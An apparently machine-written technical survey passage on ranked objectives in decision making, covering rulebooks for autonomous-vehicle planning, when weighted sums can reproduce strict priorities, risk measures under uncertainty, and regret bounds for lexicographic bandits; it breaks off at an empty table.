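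Their example is a traveller choosing flights by airline, time and class. The traveller prefers a daytime economy flight with KLM to a night-time business flight with KLM, and finds that night-time flight at least as good as a daytime economy flight with LAN. The airline must come first, with KLM preferred. If time came first, the first answer would mean that day beats night, so the LAN flight would beat the night flight, contradicting the second answer. Class cannot come first for the same reason. Next comes either time, with day preferred, or class, with economy preferred. Either way, a daytime economy flight with LAN beats a night-time business flight with LAN, a pair the traveller was not asked about.

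The same reasoning works in the lane case. Suppose the designer knows the reward vectors but none of the priorities, leaving 24 possible rankings of the four objectives. A person says that passing within the lane is better than crossing the line, and that crossing the line is better than driving into the obstacle. The first answer implies that lane keeping or progress ranks above clearance. The second implies that safety or clearance ranks above both lane keeping and progress. The first answer rules out clearance, so safety must come first. Four rankings remain. Passing also beats crossing widely under all four, but the answers don't determine whether the person cares more about lane keeping or progress.

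To check whether a conclusion follows, a program adds its negation to the stated preferences and looks for a ranking that satisfies them all. If there is none, the conclusion follows. Wilson and George show that a program can do this efficiently for a fairly rich set of preference statements by building a ranking one feature at a time.

This method considers every ranking of the objectives that fits people's answers, whereas the every-ranking test considers every ranking that fits the designer's priorities. One more question may therefore be enough to settle an undecided pair. The method cannot accommodate an answer of "incomparable", because a complete ranking of the objectives makes every two options comparable. A single careless answer can also rule out every ranking, and then every conclusion follows, including contradictory ones.

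Contradictory answers can still be informative. Suppose three options earn (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on two objectives, and a person prefers the third option to each of the others. Preferring it to the first option requires ranking the second objective higher, but preferring it to the second option requires ranking the first objective higher. No lexicographic ranking fits both answers, so if the person repeats them, they are probably trading the objectives off against each other.

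*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook against human judgements of driving. The researchers built 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways for a car to drive through it, and asked multiple annotators which of two ways they preferred. Experts designed 14 driving rules, each with a measure of how far a drive violates it. The researchers then compared a rulebook, written without looking at the data, with models trained on the data, including decision trees and logistic regression. The 14 rules were enough to predict the annotators' choices with high accuracy. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the trained models, which the researchers considered acceptable because its verdicts were easy to explain.

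The comparison put the rulebook at a disadvantage, since the other models were trained on the annotators' choices. But it doesn't show that the annotators used strict priorities, because logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores, also predicted their choices well.

### What "incomparable" may record

A person might answer "incomparable" because the objectives conflict, or because they are tired, in a hurry or unable to see how close the car came to the obstacle. Drago and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of cause but model only conflict. In their earlier experiments, replacing some of the expert's answers with random ones made the learned model worse, because the model had no way to separate mistakes from considered answers. They know of no dataset of human judgements that includes both indifference and incomparability, so how often each cause occurs is an open question.

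To separate the causes of "incomparable" answers, a study could include pairs in which one option is better on every objective, where conflict between objectives can't be the cause. If people answered "incomparable" for 5% of these pairs and 40% of conflicting pairs, carelessness would probably explain only a small part of the 40%. The study could also give a randomly chosen half of the participants more time and exact measurements. Answers due to haste or ignorance should be less common in that half, while those due to conflict should mostly remain.

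Follow-up questions could also ask participants which option is better on each objective, and a separate answer such as "I can't tell from this video" would keep missing information out of the "incomparable" category. The study could then repeat some pairs with one option improved, as in the small-improvement test. If two options were merely too close to tell apart, and the improvement is more than twice the smallest difference the person notices on that objective, the person will now prefer the improved one.

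## When weights can stand in for priorities

Most planners and learning programs search for the option that maximizes a single number. They could handle ranked objectives without any changes if each action had one score, and these scores *represented* the relation that the reward vectors and priorities define between actions. This means that *a* scores at least as high as *b* exactly when *a* is at least as good as *b*. The simplest candidate for such a score is a weighted sum of the rewards.

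### Incomparability needs more than one score

A single score can't represent incomparability, even when there are only two actions, because it either ranks them or ties them. A family of scores can represent it if a counts as at least as good as b exactly when a scores at least as high as b on every member of the family. In the lane case, two weighted sums are enough. The weights below are for safety, lane keeping, clearance and progress, in that order.

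| Action | Weights 20, 10, 5, 1 | Weights 20, 5, 10, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass within the lane | 33 | 28 |
| Cross the line | 27 | 32 |
| Cross the line widely | 26 | 31 |
| Drive into the obstacle | 14 | 9 |
| Mirror route | 27 | 32 |

The two scores order the actions in the same way as the two complete rankings of the objectives, so together they reproduce all ten relations between the actions.

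Economists call such a family a *multi-utility representation*, and every preorder has one. For each action x, define a score that is 1 for every action at least as good as x and 0 for the rest. Suppose a is at least as good as b. If b scores 1 for some x, then b is at least as good as x, so by transitivity a is too and also scores 1. Therefore b never scores higher than a. Conversely, suppose b never scores higher than a. Since b gets 1 on the score defined for x = b, a must also get 1 on it, so a is at least as good as b.

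Averaging the two scores amounts to merging lane keeping and clearance with equal weights. The two actions are then no longer incomparable, because passing scores higher than crossing the line, 30.5 to 29.5.

### Debreu's argument

A complete ranking of the objectives removes incomparability, but there may still be no single score that represents the resulting order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for two objectives that can take any real value. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose safety ranks above progress and some score represents the lexicographic order.

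1. For each safety value s, the vector (s, 2) is better than (s, 1), so it has a higher score. The two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
2. If t is greater than s, then (t, 1) is better than (s, 2), so the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. The intervals don't overlap, so each safety value has a different fraction.
4. There are too few fractions for this. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but not all the real numbers.

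Measuring safety more coarsely can help, but measuring progress more coarsely doesn't, because the proof uses only two values of progress. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) proves that a score exists exactly when every objective, except possibly the least important, has only countably many levels.

For example, let safety be 0 or 1 and let progress p be any real number. The score "safety plus eᵖ/(1 + eᵖ)" ranks actions by safety and then by progress. The second term rises with p but stays between 0 and 1, so every unsafe action scores below 1 and every safe one above 1. No weighted sum could do this, since enough progress would outweigh any fixed weight on safety.

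Computers store only finitely many numbers, so Debreu's result doesn't strictly apply to programs. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) conclude in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* that it has no practical effect. But a finite version of the problem remains, because a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values and so can't keep all of the roughly 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers in order.

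### How large the weights must be

Weights do work when rewards are bounded and their differences cannot be arbitrarily small. Number the objectives from 1, the most important, to n. For objective i, let the *gap* gᵢ be the smallest nonzero difference between two possible rewards, and the *range* Rᵢ the largest difference. A weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order if the weight wᵢ of every objective satisfies

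wᵢgᵢ > wᵢ₊₁Rᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙRₙ.

The left side is the least that a win on objective i can add to the score, and the right side is the most that losses on all the lower-ranked objectives can subtract from it. If every combination of rewards is possible, the condition is also necessary, because some pair of vectors will combine the smallest win with the largest losses.

In the lane case, safety, lane keeping and clearance each have a gap and a range of 1, and progress has a range of 3. The weights 20, 10, 5 and 1 pass the test, since 5 > 3, 10 > 5 + 3 and 20 > 10 + 5 + 3. The smallest whole-number weights that pass are 16, 8, 4 and 1, which give each of the 32 possible reward vectors a different score from 1 to 32.

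Measuring a higher objective more finely requires larger weights. If clearance could take values in steps of 0.01, its weight would have to exceed 300, and the weights of the objectives ranked above it would have to grow too. As the steps shrink towards zero, the required weight grows without limit.

Weights must also grow when rewards add up. Suppose the car faces 100 such choices in a row and the priorities apply to the totals. Total progress can now differ by 300, and the totals for lane keeping and clearance by 100 each, but a single lapse on a higher objective still changes that objective's total by only 1.

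| Objective | Smallest whole-number weight, one step | Smallest whole-number weight, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 16 | 3,070,501 |
| Lane keeping | 8 | 30,401 |
| Clearance | 4 | 301 |
| Progress | 1 | 1 |

If a designer kept the weights 20, 10, 5 and 1, the agent would drive into one obstacle to gain 21 extra units of progress elsewhere.

Discounting doesn't solve this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-unit safety loss at the hundredth step shrinks to about 0.00003, while differences in progress can add up to almost 30. The weight on safety would have to exceed a million just to outweigh progress.

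### Rewards for satisfying rules

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids small gaps by ranking paths mainly by which rules they satisfy. Each of N completely ranked rules has a *robustness*, which is positive or zero if the path satisfies the rule and negative otherwise. Satisfying rule i earns a^(N−i+1) points, where a is a constant above 2. To break ties, the paper adds the average robustness of all the rules, with each robustness kept between −a/2 and a/2.

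With three rules and a = 2.01, the value used in the experiments, the rules are worth about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. A path that satisfies only the first rule still beats one that satisfies only the other two, because the second path gets 6.05 points for its rules and at most 2.01 from the average, for a total of at most 8.06.

A score that jumps from zero to full points at the boundary of a rule gives an optimiser no indication of which way to move. The planner therefore replaces each jump with a steep S-shaped curve, but the proof covers only the version with jumps. One of the paper's plots uses a curve that gives a path 57% of the points for satisfying a rule by 0.01 and 43% for missing it by 0.01. Suppose one path satisfies the first of three rules by 0.01 and breaks the other two by 0.5, while a second path misses the first rule by 0.01 and satisfies the other two by 0.5. The first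 path should score higher, but it scores about 4.3 and the second about 9.8.

The planner first scores 7,776 rough paths and then improves the best one with ten optimisation steps. In six simulated scenarios with six or seven rules, it took about a tenth of a second per plan. Checking every combination of rules could have required 64 or 128 separate optimisations. The simulated car changed lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle, used the shoulder when the next lane was occupied, and stopped if it was moving slowly enough. The planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move, so the tests didn't include prediction errors.

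The bigger limitation is that priorities don't affect the comparison between two paths that break the same rules. Suppose two paths both break the top two rules. The first has robustness −0.1 and −0.9 on those rules, and the second has −0.2 and −0.1. The first breaks the top rule less, but the second wins because its average robustness is higher. Penlington and colleagues prove that this can happen, which is consistent with Veer and colleagues' theorem because the theorem leaves such ties to the designer. When a collision is unavoidable, the planner could therefore choose a harder impact to comply better with a minor rule.

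### Weights that grow during the search

Penlington and colleagues use the size of each violation and minimise

λᴺr₀ + λᴺ⁻¹r₁ + … + λr_(N−1),

where r₀ is the violation of the most important rule and λ is a number that the program increases as it searches. For any two fixed options, the most important rule on which they differ eventually decides the comparison.

How large λ must be depends on the options. If one option violates the top rule by 0.001 and another violates only the next rule, by 1, the second option is better, but its score is lower only once λ exceeds 1,000. Smaller differences require a larger λ, so no fixed value works for every pair. The paper's formal definition also needs a small repair. It requires the ratio of the better option's score to the worse one's to approach a number below 1, but the ratio approaches 1 if both options violate a higher rule equally. Comparing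 the difference between the scores avoids this problem.

The method assumes that the rules are completely ranked and smooth, and that the slope of a rule is zero exactly where an option satisfies it. Read literally, the last assumption excludes many of the unavoidable violations that rulebooks are meant to handle. If no option satisfies a rule, and the least bad option is not at the edge of the available range, the slope at that option is zero even though it breaks the rule.

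One version of the algorithm finishes a full optimisation before each increase in λ, and a faster version increases λ after every optimisation step. In simulations with five rules, both versions steered around a pedestrian at 50 km/h, when the car could not stop in time, and stopped in the lane at 18 km/h. In another test, both versions returned the car to its own lane after overtaking, but the reward designed by Veer and colleagues kept it going straight in the oncoming lane. The car would have broken the drivable-area rule either way, and moving back would also have broken the lane-centring rule.

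Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that large values of λ can make the calculation unstable. With five rules and λ at 10,000, the largest weight is 10¹⁶ times the smallest. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so when the violation of the highest-ranked rule is around 1, a change of similar size in the violation of the lowest-ranked rule can be lost to rounding.

### Packing the bands into one number

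Halder and colleagues sort each violation into numbered bands, so different bands are at least 1 apart, and then write the band numbers one after another in binary. In their example, collision avoidance ranks above progress, and progress above staying in the lane. Collision has two bands and takes one bit, progress has seven and takes three, and lane keeping has four and takes two. The score is therefore 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band, and lower is better.

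| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the lane soonest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Leaves the lane for longer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but stays out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays behind the obstacle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the obstacle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower objectives share five bits and can add at most 31, so they never outweigh a collision. Each objective has its own bits, and the designer can choose its bands without considering the others. The score exactly reproduces the lexicographic order of the bands, but this order can differ from that of the original violations when two values fall in the same band.

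The score changes in jumps, so the planner needs a method that doesn't rely on gradients. It samples many possible paths and concentrates later samples around the better ones. The main experiment used 12 objectives, two with two possible values each and ten with 32, so the score needed 52 bits. A double-precision number can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, so this score fits, but adding another 32-value objective would exceed the limit. Halder and colleagues point out that software for larger whole numbers is widely available.

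An alternative to using a single score is to optimise the objectives one at a time, with each stage preserving the best values from earlier stages. In a comparison across 1,750 traffic scenarios, the single score took 0.38 seconds on average and the staged method took 4.9 seconds. The staged method failed to find a usable path in 51.3% of scenarios. When it succeeded, its paths were of nearly the same quality as those from the single score. However, both methods used the same sampling solver, which enforced the earlier values by throwing away samples that missed them. A solver designed for such constraints might fail less often.

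In a simpler test with a known best answer, the solver's score averaged 0.26% above the optimum. This figure is a poor measure of how well the solver did on the lower objectives, because the top objectives dominate the score and even a large loss on a lower one barely changes it.

### Dropping the continuity axiom

The case for a single reward also has a theoretical basis. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between *lotteries*, which give each outcome with some probability. They proved that a person compares lotteries by the expected value of a single utility number exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Three are completeness (no two lotteries are incomparable), transitivity and Independence. The fourth, *continuity*, requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as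 q.

A strict priority on safety violates continuity. Let p be a fast, safe trip, q a slow, safe trip and r a collision. Then p is better than q, but any mixture of p and r with even a tiny chance of collision is worse than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the three axioms other than continuity, each outcome has a vector of utilities, and the person compares lotteries by the lexicographic order of their expected vectors. The vectors can be infinitely long, but finite vectors are enough if there are finitely many outcomes.

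Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, extend this result to Markov decision processes, where an outcome is a sequence of events. They add an axiom called *memorylessness*. After any given event, either preferences about the future are the same as before, or nothing that follows matters because the event ends the process. The utility of a sequence is then

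utility = reward of the first event + Γ × utility of the rest,

where Γ is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. Γ can let the future value of a higher objective affect a lower one, but not the reverse. An additional axiom about delays makes Γ an ordinary discount factor.

The theorem states that the vectors have finite length, but the axioms alone don't guarantee this. Suppose there is only one kind of event, so sequences differ only in length. Let one lottery be better than another if it gives a higher probability to the shortest length at which their probabilities differ. This preference satisfies all the axioms, but representing it requires a separate objective for every length. The theorem therefore requires finite dimension as an extra assumption.

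Two objectives are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome, any lottery with a chance of it is worse than any safe lottery, and continuity holds among the safe lotteries. The first objective is then the probability of staying safe, and the second is the reward. Each reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so a reward of 10 followed by a 90% chance of safety counts as 9.

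Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that in a finite process with proper discounting (every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1), some fixed policy without random choices is lexicographically best from every starting state. The same is true with a single reward. There may be no such policy when an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, because the best policy may then have to randomise or depend on the starting state. The theorem doesn't directly cover the two-objective safety model, where the diagonal entry for safety is exactly 1 because a collision is equally bad whenever it happens. A fixed time limit, as in the paper's four-step example, avoids this problem.

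These theorems all assume completeness, so they rule out incomparability. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* uses Aumann's theorem to prove a related result that also covers incomplete preferences.

### Real trade-offs and hidden exchange rates

The best argument for weights is that people accept trade-offs. Driving through a town at 5 km/h is safer than driving at 30, but hardly anyone thinks cars should always go that slowly. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities are suitable only when objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. Weights are also convenient because a standard solver or learning algorithm can use the weighted sum directly. If the environment is known and fixed, with finitely many states and actions, large enough weights on the higher-priority objectives can even make the best policy under the weighted sum agree with the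 priorities.

If a designer has a complete ranking of the objectives and finitely many actions, suitable weights always select the lexicographically best action. This holds despite the familiar criticism that weighted sums miss some good compromises. For example, if three actions earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no weights select the third, although neither of the others dominates it.

A more serious objection is that weights don't show whether the designer intended an exchange rate. One designer might give safety a weight of 20 and progress a weight of 1 because avoiding a collision is worth 20 units of progress. Another might choose the same weights to give safety strict priority, expecting that progress would never differ by as much as 20 units. Their programs would be identical, but they would want different behaviour on a longer trip, where progress could differ by more than that.

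Weights chosen to enforce priorities also need to change with the situation. If a longer road raises the range of progress from 3 to 30, the smallest whole-number weights for a single choice go from 16, 8, 4 and 1 to 124, 62, 31 and 1, although no priority has changed. The method of Halder and colleagues still needs some adjustment, because they set an upper limit for the bands of most objectives by hand. Veer and colleagues used the same settings in all six scenarios. Their rules need less adjustment because satisfying a rule earns the same number of points on any road.

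A designer who wants weights to enforce priorities can store each objective's gap and range along with its weight. A program can then recompute the weights when a range changes, and report an error if a reward falls outside the range that the weights were built for.

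## Comparing actions whose rewards are random or only estimated

The comparisons so far assume that the chooser knows each action's rewards. But when a car passes a group of pedestrians, one of them might step into the road, so the same manoeuvre may end in a collision one day and not another. Each action then has a probability distribution over reward vectors, and the chooser must decide what to compare before applying any priorities.

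### Three ways to compare random rewards

The simplest method replaces each reward with its average and compares these *expected vectors*. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a patient who cares about efficacy and comfort must choose between two treatment plans. Plan A gives an (efficacy, comfort) reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A's expected vector is (0.5, 0.5), which Pareto dominates B's. But the patient wants a balance and values an outcome at efficacy times comfort, so A is worth 0 either way, while B is worth about 0.2. Averages suit someone who will repeat a choice many times, but this patient will probably follow a plan only once.

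A *risk measure* summarizes each objective's distribution in one number and can give more weight to bad results. The crudest risk measure is the worst case. A's worst result is 0 on each objective and B's is 0.45, so B dominates A by this measure.

The third method compares whole distributions. Action a has *first-order stochastic dominance* over b if, for every level, a is no more likely than b to end at or below that level. For example, an 80% chance of earning 3 and a 20% chance of earning 1 dominates a 50% chance of each. With several objectives, "at or below" means at or below on all of them at once. Neither plan A nor plan B dominates the other, because A is more likely to have an efficacy of 0.4 or less (50% against 0%), while B is more likely to have an efficacy of 0.5 or less (100% against 50%).

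| Method | Result for the two plans |
|---|---|
| Expected vectors | A dominates |
| Worst case on each objective | B dominates |
| Whole distributions | Neither dominates |

Röpke and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, *distributional dominance*, which also requires a strict improvement on at least one objective taken by itself. An action that distributionally dominates another also has the better expected vector, so this method never discards an action that comparing expected vectors would keep. It can still discard the action the patient prefers. Suppose plan C earns (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal chances, and plan D earns (1.1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. D distributionally dominates C, yet the patient values C at 0.5 on average and D at 0. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that the dominating action has higher expected utility for people to whom more of one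 objective never makes the other more valuable, a group that excludes this patient.

Expected values and risk measures give each action one number per objective, so rulebook dominance applies unchanged and remains transitive. Comparing whole distributions requires Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens's rule for combining relations, because stochastic dominance can leave two actions incomparable on a single objective.

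### Risk-aware rulebooks

In the first of two 2026 papers on the subject, Wongpiromsarn builds on the second method. The designer gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Lower numbers are better here, because rules measure violations. The program finds the distribution of a rule's violation for each path the car might take, computes its risk, and replaces the violation with the

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0).

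All risks at or below the threshold therefore count as equal, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them.

The paper discusses two measures besides the expected value and the worst case. *Value at risk* at 99% is the smallest level that the violation stays at or below with at least 99% probability. *Conditional value at risk* at 99% is the average violation in the worst 1% of cases.

In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes someone more likely to cross, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and violations are measured by the squared speed at impact. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

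| Path | Chance of a collision | Squared speed at impact | Expected collision violation | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Flow 1.77 |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | 0 | Flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | Lane 1 |

Keeping speed has a lower expected violation than slowing gently, but a higher worst-case violation. Neither path stochastically dominates the other on the collision rule, because keeping speed makes a collision less likely but more severe. Conditional value at risk can favour either path, depending on the fraction of worst cases it averages over. Over the worst 0.2% of cases, the average violation is 112.5 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing. Over the worst 0.1%, it is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing.

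The measure and threshold for collisions can decide which path the car takes. With value at risk at 99.9% and a threshold of zero, the car keeps its speed, because this setting allows a 0.1% chance of a collision. At any level above 99.9%, only braking and moving over satisfy the collision rule. The car then brakes if the lane-keeping threshold is below 1 metre and moves over otherwise. Slowing gently can be the best path under the worst-case measure if the collision threshold is at least 175 but below 225 and the other thresholds are zero. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every setting. But some settings are much harder to defend than others. For example, a worst-case threshold of 175 allows even a certain collision at 13 metres per second, or about 48 km/h.

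Because each path has one excess risk per rule, Wongpiromsarn proves that the result is an ordinary rulebook, so preferences between paths never form a cycle. A path is *safe* if it exceeds no threshold. A safe path dominates every unsafe path, and no path dominates a safe one. The planner is indifferent among safe paths. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, a path with a 0.09% chance ties with a path that has none, provided both meet the other thresholds. As with fixed bands, adding the original risks as lowest-ranked rules would break such ties.

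Another result helps explain why a path was chosen. If a rejected path has a lower excess risk on some rule, then in scenarios with positive probability, the chosen path violates some rule that does not rank lower less than the rejected path does. This assumes only that a path that is never worse on a rule can't have a higher risk on it. The explanation may be weak, though, because those scenarios could have a total probability of one in a million. A stronger version needs the rejected path to do better in only a single scenario, but it requires that reducing the violation with any positive probability, without increasing it elsewhere, always lowers the risk. Of the four measures, only the expected value always meets this condition.

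Existing rulebook planners can handle these rules only if every rule uses expected values and its violations add up along the path. The second paper, Wongpiromsarn's study of optimal control, presents a method for other risk measures. The method assumes that a policy is a list of numbers from a closed and bounded set, that the program can compute the risk of any policy it tries, and that the designer knows a limit on how fast each risk can change as those numbers change. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists.

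The program first puts the rules in a complete order that respects the stated priorities. It then divides the policies into boxes and tests the centre of each. Suppose each policy is set by one number, the risk changes by at most 2 per unit of that number, and the centre of a box of width 0.1 has a risk of 0.30. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 0.20 and 0.40, so with a threshold of 0.15, its excess risk is at least 0.05. If the program has found a policy with an excess of 0.03, it can discard the whole box. It divides the remaining boxes further, and moves to the next rule when it has met the threshold or used up its computing time.

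However long the program runs, it reports a valid limit, called a gap, on how far the chosen policy can be from the best policy still under consideration for each rule. Under further assumptions, these gaps shrink to zero as computing time increases. Until then, the method allows small losses on high-ranked rules, much like filtering with a slack. The number of boxes can also grow quickly. With boxes of width 0.01, the program needs 100 boxes if a policy consists of one number between 0 and 1, but ten billion if it consists of five, unless it can discard large boxes early.

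### Strict priority under risk

Suppose one route has a 0.0100000 chance of a collision and another has a 0.0100001 chance but makes far more progress. If safety has strict priority and the chooser compares expected values, the chooser takes the first route, however much more progress the second makes. The second route's extra risk is one collision in ten million trips. Almost every choice changes the chance of a collision slightly, so progress would almost never affect the decision.

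Philosophers have made the same objection to moral theories with absolute priorities. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), argues that such theories have one of three problems, depending on how they treat risk. If any chance of violating the higher-priority reason counts, the theory is absurdly demanding. If only violations that are certain to happen count, the theory hardly ever applies, since hardly anything is certain. If only chances above some threshold count, the theory can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both.

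Frank Jackson and Michael Smith developed the third problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot the skier, who may be innocent. Suppose a theory forbids killing innocent people but permits the shot if the chance of innocence is below 5%. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, the theory permits each shot. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8%, so the theory forbids the two shots taken together.

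Wongpiromsarn's thresholds have the same advantage and weakness. With a threshold of 0.02 on the chance of a collision, the two routes tie on safety, so the car chooses between them by progress. But a car that accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision at every group of pedestrians has about an even chance of hitting someone by the 693rd group. The original problem also remains at the threshold, where a route with a 0.0200001 chance of a collision still loses to one with a 0.0200000 chance, however much more progress it makes. If every available route is above the threshold, strict priority applies to all of them again.

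A designer could apply the threshold to a longer period instead. Keeping the total chance of a collision below 1% over 1,000 equally risky trips requires limiting the chance on each trip to about 1 in 100,000. But if a manufacturer's cars make a million such trips, at least one collision is almost certain, so the whole fleet cannot meet a 1% threshold. A limit on the expected number of collisions works better at that scale, because expected numbers add up across trips and cars.

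With such a limit, the designer still has to decide which trips may use the permitted risk. Suppose the limit leaves room for an extra risk of 0.001, and two trips could each use all of it. Using it would save ten minutes on the first trip and two on the second. It makes sense to use it on the first, which amounts to treating 0.001 of risk as worth somewhere between two and ten minutes. So a strict limit on total risk leads to an exchange rate between safety and progress in individual choices. This seems the most defensible form of the threshold reply, but it gives up strict priority in the choices the car makes.

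### When the learner has to estimate the rewards

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions called *arms* and sees only the chosen arm's reward, which is random. The learner has to balance trying arms it knows little about against choosing the arm that looks best so far. Its *regret* is the total expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time.

With ranked objectives, the best arm is the one whose expected reward vector ranks highest in the lexicographic order. *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017) studies two objectives and points out that a learner that maximises only the first can't identify this arm, because several arms may tie on that objective.

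Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, explain why ties are a problem. Suppose two arms have the same expected reward on the first objective, and one is better on the second. The learner can become confident about the second objective, but it can never be sure that the arms tie on the first, even though enough trials would eventually reveal any real difference. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, narrowing the difference to within 0.001, at two standard errors, takes about eight million trials of each arm. A difference of 0.0001 would still be possible, and it would be enough to reverse the choice.

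Hüyük and Tekin get round this by giving the learner prior knowledge. In one version, the learner is given the best arm's expected reward on every objective, but not told which arm it is. It looks for an arm whose average rewards are all close to these values, within a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. In the other version, it is given a value for each objective that is slightly below the best arm's reward, but above the reward of any arm that ties with the best arm on all higher objectives and is worse on this one. In both versions, the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues.

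Knowing the best arm's expected reward on one objective also helps with the others. In one simulation, the three arms had expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). Over 100,000 rounds, a learner that knew both of the best arm's expected rewards lost an average of 12 on the first objective, while a version that ignored the second objective lost 334. The first learner could easily rule out the third arm because its second reward was 0.9, well above the best arm's 0.5. When the third arm's second reward was also 0.5, the first learner lost 321.

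Designers will rarely know the best arm's rewards in advance. It is more realistic to assume they have a set of targets, such as minimum standards. Hüyük and Tekin prove a similar fixed limit for a learner that only has to find an arm that meets every target.

Without prior knowledge, their learner keeps an interval of plausible values for each arm and links two arms if their intervals overlap. Overlap isn't transitive, for the same reason that being within a tolerance isn't, so the learner keeps every arm that a chain of overlaps connects to the most promising one. It continues to test arms with wide intervals to limit how far a chain can stretch. Regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for the best methods with one objective. For a million rounds, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000.

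This bound is on *priority-based regret*, a lenient measure that counts a loss on an objective only when the chosen arm ties with the best arm on every higher-ranked objective. *Priority-free regret* counts every loss, and a gain on an objective reduces it. If the best arm earns (0.5, 0.5), choosing an arm that earns (0.5, 0) adds 0.5 to the priority-based regret on the second objective. Choosing an arm that earns (0.499999, 0) adds only 0.000001 on the first objective and nothing on the second. A learner could therefore do very badly on the second objective and still have almost no priority-based regret.

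### Limiting the trade-off between objectives

*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) achieves better bounds on priority-free regret by assuming a limit on how strongly the objectives conflict. It assumes that any arm's advantage over the best arm on a lower objective is at most λ times its largest loss on the objectives ranked above that one. If the lane case ranks lane keeping above clearance, passing within the lane is best. Compared with that, crossing the line gains 1 on clearance and loses 1 on lane keeping, and driving into the obstacle gains 1 on progress and loses 1 on safety, so λ can be 1.

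One of their two algorithms uses λ to remove arms on all objectives at once. Let c be a margin of error large enough to cover the error in every estimate for the remaining arms.

1. On the first objective, drop every arm whose estimate is more than 2c below the highest one. The best arm survives, because errors in two estimates can add up to at most 2c.
2. Each survivor is now at most 4c worse than the best arm on the first objective. By the assumption, it can be at most 4λc better on the second.
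3. On the second objective, drop every arm whose estimate is more than (2 + 4λ)c below the highest remaining one. The best arm survives again.
4. Continue down the objectives with wider allowances, then try the arm with the least certain estimates, reduce c and repeat.

This is filtering in stages, with a slack that shrinks as the learner collects data. The learner no longer has to confirm a tie by trial alone, because λ limits how close a near-tie can be. If λ is 1 and one arm is 0.1 better than the best arm on the second objective, it must be at least 0.1 worse on the first, which the learner can detect. If λ is 1,000, the difference on the first objective might be only 0.0001. So λ is another form of prior knowledge, and the paper lists removing the need for it as future work. The paper's other algorithm doesn't use λ but must know how many arms tie for best at each level.

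A learner that knows λ can need fewer trials than the known minimum for a single objective. Suppose λ is 1 and an arm is 0.01 worse than the best on the first objective and 0.5 worse on the second. The number of trials needed to reject it is roughly proportional to 10,000 using the first objective and to 16 using the second. This doesn't contradict the minimum, which applies to a learner that has only one kind of reward and doesn't know λ.

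Similar assumptions support results for more complex problems. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first regret bounds for reinforcement learning with ranked objectives, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. *Safe Multi-Objective Linear Bandits with Hierarchical Preferences* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2026) requires the learner to earn nearly as much as a known baseline on every objective, either in total or in every round. In *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), each arm is a matrix, which can describe a pairing such as a flight with a hotel.

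The bounds below leave out constants and logarithms. For objective i, Λᵢ stands for 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1).

| Problem | Bound on regret for objective i | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
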